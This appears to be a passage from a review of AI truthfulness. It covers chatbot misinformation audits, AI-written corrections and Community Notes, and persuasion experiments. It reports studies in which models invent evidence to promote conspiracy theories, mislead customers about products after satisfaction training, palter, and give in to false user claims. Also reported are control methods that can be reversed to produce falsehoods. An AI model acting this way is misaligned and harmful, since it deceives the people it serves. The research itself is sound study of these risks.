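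A program can also make a model abstain without further training. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. The program returned the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results before and after this check for four leading models of 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's scores.

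| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. All four models would therefore have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Like regeneration, the check probably works less well on myths that a model has learned.

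Telling the models about the penalty did not prevent overconfidence. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points and no consistency check, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

### How assistants perform

The most favourable of the recent audits comes from NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR. They took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the falsehood was true, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a site that Russia had shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

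The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel, they left the falsehood entirely unchallenged in only 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, which happened in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did.

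The remaining chatbot answers, nearly a fifth, were muddled. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer mentioned a lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph and at the end.

Chatbots did worse on the practical details of voting. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services before the American midterm elections. McQue (2026) reported its October results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong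 or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit behind the study says it found similar results on the website.

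Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, published a less favourable analysis in August 2026. Since February, its reporters had asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims just before publishing articles on them. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, mostly about pictures and video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a broken aircraft window as real. Some models corrected their errors once the article was online, but others repeated them or made new ones.

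OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the programming interface instead of the ordinary app, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims in a later test. But by then the website could probably draw on Full Fact's published corrections.

*Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026), from a University of Arizona team, reports how seven models responded when a user kept insisting on something false. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. All seven accepted false statements more readily on obscure subjects, as one would expect if rarely mentioned facts are the least secure. Four of the models, however,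 corrected every error when given a second chance. All seven are now old, so the rankings are of historical interest, but a test with only one question per conversation would miss this kind of failure in any model.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits covered different kinds of facts. Some of NPR's narratives had circulated for months, which gave others time to publish rebuttals that a chatbot could find. Full Fact asked its first questions before it had published its own correction, often about an image with no reliable description online. Voting rules are available from official sources, but a chatbot has to find the page for the right place and year.

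They also defined failure differently. NPR judged the main point of each answer, not every sentence. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a stricter study by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Longer answers are more likely to fail this test because they make more claims. If each claim has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 34% chance of containing an error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate for election answers rose to 90%.

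Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that chatbots got basic information wrong in AI-written voter guides at rates "as high as 48 percent". That headline figure is the top of a range, not an average. Full Fact's 39 errors cannot be turned into a rate because its article does not give the total number of questions.

Given these differences, the results are compatible. A chatbot with web search is a reasonable place to start checking a widely discussed claim, but it is much less reliable for a new photograph or a local deadline.

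### Standards of truthfulness

Companies decide for themselves how accurate their chatbots should be. Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 that AI systems should instead meet a common standard, stricter than the one for people. It would rule out only negligent falsehoods, the ones a system should have caught.

They give two main reasons for treating AI differently from people. Laws against lying often depend on an intention to deceive and on personal liability, neither of which applies easily to a program that could tell tailored falsehoods to millions of people. High standards should also be easier to enforce and justify for AI than for people. Regulators can monitor a program's statements more easily than a person's and automate much of the checking, and few people would defend a program's right to lie.

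The rule would help more people than those it saves from deception. Someone who can't tell true AI statements from false ones has to distrust both, so a reliable standard would make the true ones more useful. Evans and colleagues suggest certification bodies to assess whole systems and adjudication bodies to rule on individual statements when someone challenges them. Either industry or government could set them up, and the minimum standard could rise as the technology improved.

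One objection to steering a model towards truth is that someone must decide what is true. A government could use that power for censorship or propaganda. Even an honest body could make its mistakes permanent if every chatbot had to repeat the current consensus and nobody heard the evidence against it.

Evans and colleagues reply that the rules should target only egregious untruths and should not force AI systems to agree with one another. An AI system could still propose an unconventional theory if it did so truthfully, for instance by presenting the theory as unproven. They add that earlier rulings should not tightly bind adjudicators, and that the rules should not restrict human speech.

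This reply is convincing for a claim about a voting deadline, which can be checked against an official record. It is weaker for claims that embarrass the government, because the adjudicators the government appoints would also decide which falsehoods are egregious. The proposed limits would reduce the damage a captured body could do, but they would not prevent its capture.

The recent audits show a smaller version of the same problem. NPR relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks to decide which narratives were false. Google did not dispute those facts, but it objected that many of the answers counted as failures had offered useful context and links. Even when everyone agrees on the facts, someone still has to decide whether an answer that opens with a falsehood and adds a caveat later counts as truthful.

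## Generated corrections and what makes them persuasive

A truthful chatbot helps people who ask it questions. Someone who already believes a falsehood may never ask, and may need a correction, which is a text written to lower belief in a false claim. A generated correction is one that a language model writes, usually in response to a particular post or person. The myth about knuckles shows how it differs from other common responses:

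| Response | What the believer sees |
|---|---|
| Warning label | "Disputed" |
| Fact-check verdict | "False", often with a link to an article |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss that claim" |
| Generated correction | "The pop comes from gas in the joint fluid, and people who crack their knuckles don't get arthritis more often" |

A label that marks a claim as false doesn't explain why readers should doubt it. The fact-checking article behind the label may give good reasons, but it gives every reader the same ones. A model's refusal to repeat a myth doesn't change the minds of people who already believe it.

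### Rewards for refutation, evidence and politeness

Ordinary users write most of the corrections on social media, often badly. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation*, He, Ahamad and Kumar (2023) collected 754 Twitter replies that disputed false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 38% were rude and 76% gave no evidence. One user replied "You are born to speak nothing but lies" to a post that called the vaccine gene therapy.

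The group built MisinfoCorrect, a model based on GPT-2, to write better replies. It learned first from the better Twitter replies and from 591 replies by students who had received guidance on good corrections. Reinforcement learning then rewarded five properties at once:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{polite}} + \beta\, r_{\text{refute}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{evidence}} + \theta\, r_{\text{fluent}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{relevant}}$$

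The Greek letters are weights. Three classifiers scored politeness, refutation and evidence. The fluency reward was the inverse of perplexity, and the relevance reward was the similarity in meaning between the reply and the post. Training with one reward at a time showed that the rewards compete:

| Rewards | Politeness | Refutation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.693 |
| Politeness only | 0.953 | 0.724 | 0.627 |
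| Refutation only | 0.794 | 0.968 | 0.623 |
| Evidence only | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| All five | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.723 |

A model rewarded only for politeness contradicted people less. Training with all the rewards gave a reasonable balance, but the classifiers that supplied the rewards also graded the results. Human judges saw a smaller benefit than the classifier scores showed. Where two judges agreed, they preferred MisinfoCorrect's replies to the real Twitter replies 76% of the time. When they compared it with a similar model trained without the rewards, they preferred MisinfoCorrect in 15 cases and the other model in 11, with 15 ties.

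None of the five rewards measures truth. The evidence classifier learned to recognise supporting statements, whether or not they were accurate, so an invented statistic could earn the full reward. *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* (2024) describes a later method that adds retrieval from scientific documents. Modern assistants need less special training for this task, because a developer can ask them for a polite refutation with sources.

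### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether prompting alone could get a language model to produce corrections that persuade committed conspiracy believers. They suspected that earlier corrections had failed because believers know a lot about their theory and differ in what convinces them, so a general rebuttal misses the evidence that matters to them. Psychologists had often explained conspiracy beliefs by a need for control or belonging instead, which would make evidence nearly useless.

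The experiments involved 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory:

1. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words.
2. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100.
3. They exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, knowing that it was an AI. For the treatment group, the prompt included the participant's reasons and told the model to argue against the theory. The control group discussed something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.
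4. They rated their belief again.

The conversations averaged about eight minutes. They lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversations did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. When the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not measurably recovered. About 14% did not respond, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

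People who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview changed less, by about 6 points. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly, although the conversations had not covered them.

The corrections were accurate as well as persuasive. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims true and one misleading. About 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the conversations did not measurably lower their belief. This suggests that the model does not argue people out of true beliefs, but a group of roughly two dozen people is too small to be conclusive.

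All the participants were paid to take surveys and had agreed to talk, but many believers would not agree to talk. Every conversation combined facts, courtesy and personal attention, so the experiments can't show which of these changed people's minds.

### Tailoring an explanation to its reader

Costello and colleagues had the model answer a person's own arguments. A cruder approach tailors the message only to the reader's demographic profile. *MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) first compared several messages that were the same for all readers, then tested this kind of tailoring. People judged true and false headlines in a simulated news feed and could open a pop-up with the correct verdict before judging them again.

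| Content of the pop-up | Correct before | Correct after | False headlines flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55% | 79% | 4%, 21% |
| Statement that an AI model had checked the claim | 52% | 91% | 3%, 29% |
| Verdict and an explanation by GPT-4 | 52% | 94% | 3%, 38% |

The pop-up showed readers the right answer, so these figures mostly measure whether they accepted it. A single sentence crediting an AI model worked almost as well as an argument about the headline, which suggests the argument added little here. Readers of GPT-4's explanations also shared more false headlines afterwards (7% compared with 4%), perhaps to warn other people.

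In the second part, GPT-4 wrote explanations for readers of a specified age, gender, race, education level and political leaning. In one explanation, for a young conservative man described as uneducated, it called the reader "mate". Readers who matched at least two of the five traits judged 86% of headlines correctly, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Gabriel and colleagues call that group "non-personalized" in one passage, but elsewhere describe it as people who got explanations meant for a different kind of reader. If the second description is right, poorly matched explanations may have caused some of the gap by lowering that group's accuracy. Readers rated such explanations slightly less helpful than generic ones.

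A reviewer also found faulty reasoning in 24% of GPT-4's 373 explanations, even though every prompt had supplied the correct verdict.

### AI-written notes on X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has shown generated corrections to the public. Its Community Notes programme lets volunteers propose short, sourced notes on misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes too, while leaving the ratings to people. X admitted the first AI writer to the programme in September 2025.

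Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. One model searched the web and X for evidence. A second decided whether a note was justified, declined about 36% of posts, and wrote notes for the rest. A filter checked each note's links, length and tone. Li and Bakker compared the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

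Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful). The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources and neutral language.

X nevertheless showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

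The AI writer's main weakness was correcting posts that didn't need it, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Critical raters tagged 37% of AI notes as "not needed", compared with 26% of human notes on the same posts.

X now runs a large AI writer of its own, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The system drafts several notes for a post, selects the best with a classifier, and rejects any that other models predict will fail. It also deletes a published note if the early ratings are poor. X trained one of the system's two writing models on data about which notes people had found helpful. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed to the public. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. These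 figures come from the team that runs the programme, but X publishes the underlying notes and ratings.

Writing more notes does not guarantee that more readers will be corrected. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), earlier research found that notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one. People can also rate a note as helpful without changing their beliefs, and using such ratings to train a model trains it to write notes that raters like, which may or may not be true.

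### What makes a conversation persuasive

The best evidence on what makes language models persuasive comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Most of the positions were matters of opinion, so the results are only indirect evidence about corrections.

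Conversation itself made a difference. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The group then varied the model, its training and its instructions:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
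| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

For best-of-n selection, the reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade the participant. With this selection step, a small open 8-billion-parameter model persuaded people about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

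Every personalisation method tested added less than 1 point, even when the model received the participant's stated reasons in advance. This is consistent with Costello and colleagues' findings, because any model in a conversation can respond to what a person says. The result suggests that a profile or statement collected beforehand adds little beyond that.

The instructions mattered more. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.3 points. Other prompts added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or asking about their views before arguing. Telling the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values worked less well than the basic prompt.

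Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. But they randomly assigned prompts rather than numbers of claims, and a prompt that adds facts may also change the tone or length of a reply. The results are therefore strong evidence that fact-heavy arguments persuade, but weaker evidence that they do so because of the number of facts.

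### Inaccuracy as a by-product

The researchers also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check the 466,769 claims that the models made. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate with other prompts and 62% with the information prompt.

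That version made fewer than 10 claims per conversation with other prompts and more than 25 with the information prompt. Taking 10 and 25 as round numbers gives a rough idea of what participants read:

| Prompt | Claims | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | 10 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Information prompt | 25 | 15.5 | 9.5 |

The information prompt roughly doubled the number of true claims and quadrupled the number of false ones. One plausible reason is that a model first uses the facts it can produce most reliably, and then has to add details that are less reliable or invented.

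The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people, even though an invented fact can fit an argument perfectly. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims than with the ordinary information prompt but was no more persuasive, and its estimated effect was 0.7 points lower. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations also raised accuracy by about 5 points without a clear effect on persuasion.

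The test with fabricated information was weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that fabricated claims far more often might have produced a different result. Still, pressure to supply many facts most likely produces both the persuasion and the errors.

### AI against expert persuaders

If claim density matters this much, AI models should have an advantage over people because they can write hundreds of words in a second. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The AI models used the information prompt. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on British policy issues, compared with a neutral chat.

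| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader in the first two studies reliably beat the AI.

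The group then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching added about 1 point to their effect, which could be due to chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same study narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

In the same study, some participants talked with a version of the AI limited to human writing speed and message length. It averaged 55 words per message after a delay of 92 seconds, instead of 294 words in under a second. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. Claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings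 of how well it understood them.

The limits changed speed, length and number of claims together, so this test cannot isolate the effect of claims. Other results suggest that claims matter. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion and was a better predictor than the number of words. The debaters do not fully fit this pattern. Coaching increased their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to fewer than 5, so they matched the slowed AI with less than half as many claims. Either their claims were better chosen or something else about a skilled human writer made up the difference.

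True and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. This fits the by-product explanation, since falsehoods were no more persuasive than facts, but it also means that they worked about as well. Experiments that compare promoting falsehoods with refuting them test this more directly.

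The AI also had an advantage in a separate study of a small real decision, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a second donation decision. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

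The corrections of conspiracy theories lasted much better, with no measurable loss after two months. It may be easier to permanently change a belief about what happened than an opinion about policy, because people keep hearing arguments from both sides about policy. But nobody has followed the conspiracy believers for ten months, and the studies differ in country, model and method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

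## Does skill at correcting falsehoods carry over to spreading them?

Language models can talk people out of false beliefs, largely by supplying many relevant facts. Many researchers worry that this skill is dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful ends as readily as beneficial ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. The features that make a correction persuasive, such as many specific claims that answer the reader's own doubts, work whether or not the claims are true.
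2. Making a model argue for a falsehood instead of against it takes only a different instruction.
3. Readers can't check claims while they are reading them.
4. A model that becomes better at correcting falsehoods therefore also becomes better at spreading them.

A model told to correct the belief that cracking your knuckles is harmful might describe a study of people who did it for decades without harm. If told to spread that belief, it could describe a study in which knuckle-crackers' cartilage wore away. The person talking to it can't easily tell during the conversation which study exists.

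Each premise could be wrong. True conclusions usually have better evidence, which should help an honest persuader. Developers can train models to reject the instruction, and readers may know enough to notice a bad argument. But a liar could also have the advantage, because they can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

### Warnings from people who build control methods

Some researchers have raised this worry about their own work. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (Spangher, Hua and colleagues, 2023) extended PPLM and FUDGE to whole news articles. The user supplies a headline and a label for each sentence's role, such as "main event", "previous event" or "evaluation", and a classifier steers GPT-2 towards sentences that fit those roles. Two annotators with journalism experience judged that 89% of sentences from the most accurate version fit the requested role, compared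 with 20% for plain GPT-2 and 93% for real articles.

The method controls the form of an article but not its facts. Given a headline about a Belarusian food retailer selling shares abroad, one version produced an article about a company in Finland that quoted an apparently invented analyst. Spangher and colleagues warn that fake news outlets could use such tools to make false stories look real. Some detectors look for unusual structure in an article, so better control over structure could also defeat them.

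*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes steering directions that make a model more honest, and warns that someone could apply them in reverse to mass-produce false information. DExperts can also be reversed, by changing one sign so that it makes text more toxic instead of less. Both examples support the premise that anyone with access to a model's internals can easily reverse these methods, but they are not evidence that the resulting falsehoods would persuade anyone.

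### One model arguing both sides

The most direct test comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), who ran four studies with 3,996 American adults. The 2024 experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand had tested only corrections. The new studies used the same model to argue in both directions:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with their reasons for believing and doubting it.
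2. They rated their belief from 0 to 100. Only people who chose a number between 25 and 75 continued.
3. They exchanged messages with a language model, which argued either that the theory was true or that it was false. Chance decided which.
4. They rated their belief again.
5. Those who had heard the case for the theory then learned that the AI had probably used false claims. They talked with a second model, which rebutted those claims.

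Using undecided people avoids comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other ways. It also leaves room for belief to rise or fall. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

The first three studies used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Study 1, extra training had removed nearly all the model's safeguards, while Study 2 used the standard model. In both, researchers told the model to build the strongest possible case and allowed it to invent evidence. Study 3 also used the standard model, but replaced the permission to invent evidence with a requirement to be truthful.

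| Study | Model | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change in belief when refuting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o with a truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two studies, the model was about equally persuasive in both directions, and the small differences could be due to chance. One participant initially rated their belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49. The model cited supposed classified documents and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air. The participant's final rating was 99, and they called for everyone to stand up and demand change.

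OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and about as effectively.

Because the studies had no group that discussed something neutral, it is less certain that the two effects are equal than how large they are combined. If any conversation about a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 2 points, for example, the true effects in Study 1 would be 11.7 points for promotion and 14.1 for refutation. The gap between the two groups would still be nearly 26 points.

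People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views, religiosity and age were not reliably related to the size of the change. In Study 1, participants rated the model that promoted the theory as having stronger arguments and more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. But the paper reports these ratings inconsistently. Refutation is rated higher in its pooled analysis of all four studies, while its discussion says promotion was rated higher.

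### What the truth constraint changed

The truth constraint reduced the effect of promotion from 11.9 points to 4.6, but refutation remained about as effective as before.

Some of the drop came from non-compliance. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was told to promote the theory, it did not do so. Often it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

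The model also became less persuasive when it did comply. In those conversations, it kept only 64% of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. Combining the two groups gives

$$0.852 \times 7.6 \;-\; 0.148 \times 14.4 \;\approx\; 4.3$$

which is close to the reported 4.6. By this estimate, weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the fall and non-compliance for about 3. Costello and colleagues credit mostly non-compliance in their discussion, but their figures suggest that both mattered. The split is only approximate, because the model may have complied more often on theories with more facts in their favour.

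Even with the truth constraint, a compliant model raised belief by more than 7 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people by selecting true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context. To promote the theory that NASA faked the Moon landings, for example, a model could point out that the flag seems to ripple in the footage, that the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union, and that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk. It would only have to leave out the ordinary explanations and the surviving copies of the broadcast.

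The accuracy of the claims supports this explanation. A model with web access scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and Costello and colleagues counted claims scoring below 40 as false. In Study 1, where the model was free to invent evidence, only 26.5% of the claims made for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those made against them. The quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

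A high average score can hide one decisive false claim among many accurate ones, so these figures don't prove that the deception relied only on true statements. They do suggest that checking claims one at a time would miss much of it.

### Misleading without an instruction

A model may also mislead people without being told to. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, a customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had information about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed the product had the feature.

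| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the models had become confused or merely indifferent to the truth, the group compared their claims with their own estimates of what was true. Its "Bullshit Index" is

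$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice test, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between them. Suppose a model gives four statements the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Statements the model asserts | Correlation | Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first and second | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincere |
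| The first and fourth | 0 | 1 | Indifferent to the truth |
| The third and fourth | −0.99 | 0.01 | Systematic lying |

A liar and a sincere speaker both score low because both keep track of the truth. After the training, the models' claims depended much less on their own estimates. Liang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the models still largely represented the facts but no longer reported them reliably.

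The group also found that the training made paltering more frequent and more harmful. In one example, an assistant mentioned an investment fund's strong past returns but left out its high risks. This evidence is weaker than that on false claims, because an AI judge identified the paltering and people often disagreed about such labels. The models are also small and old. Still, the results suggest that rewarding a model for pleasing customers can lead it to use its knowledge to mislead them, even without any instruction to deceive.

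### Four newer models

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with four of the most advanced models available at the time. Each kept its default safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The last two columns cover the conversations in which the model had instructions to promote the theory.

| Model | Belief change, promoting | Belief change, refuting | Complied | False claims |
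|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 21% | 4% |

Three of the models promoted conspiracy theories readily and effectively. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok and Gemini, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. This fits the view that falsehoods themselves add little persuasive power, although the models also differed in other ways.

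GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points when told to raise it. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. A capable model therefore won't necessarily spread falsehoods when asked. But all four models received the same instructions, so the study doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would respond to someone who kept trying different wordings.

Newer models have since replaced all four and may comply at different rates. The large differences among the four are the more lasting result, because they mean that resistance to such instructions depends on developers' choices.

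### Where truth kept an advantage

Promotion and refutation differed in ways that average changes in belief don't show. In Study 1, refutation moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points and promotion moved 8% that far, but promotion produced more of the small changes. Promotion seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while refutation led a smaller number to abandon a theory they believed. The same pattern appeared in Study 4.

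The scale may explain part of this gap. Participants in Study 1 began at about 55 on average, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who began above 60 could rise by 40 points.

Corrections also undid the harm. After talking with the second model, participants who had heard the case for a theory believed it less than they had at the start, by 5.8 points in Study 1 and 3.2 in Study 2. In Study 4, people who had heard a refutation had a similar second conversation, and the refutation's effect lasted.

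The conditions for these corrections were unusually good. Participants received them immediately, having just learned that the AI had probably deceived them, and the second model could read the whole conversation and the first model's instructions. People misled outside the study would rarely have any of these advantages. Because the researchers corrected everyone immediately, as research ethics required, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

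Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to post it. After refutation, the proportion who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the proportion who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and both increases could be due to chance.

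When the model followed its instructions, refuting falsehoods changed posting about three times as much as promoting them did. The paper also reports a ratio of 28 across all conversations, but that figure includes GPT-5.2's refusals, so it is of little use for judging what a propagandist could do with a cooperative model.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs might spread less from person to person than true ones. But the posts were hypothetical, and the average participant's caution matters less if a few incautious people do most of the posting.

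### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

Costello and colleagues tested a single conversation, but people use the same chatbot repeatedly and might learn to recognise a bad one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again.

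The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

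| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
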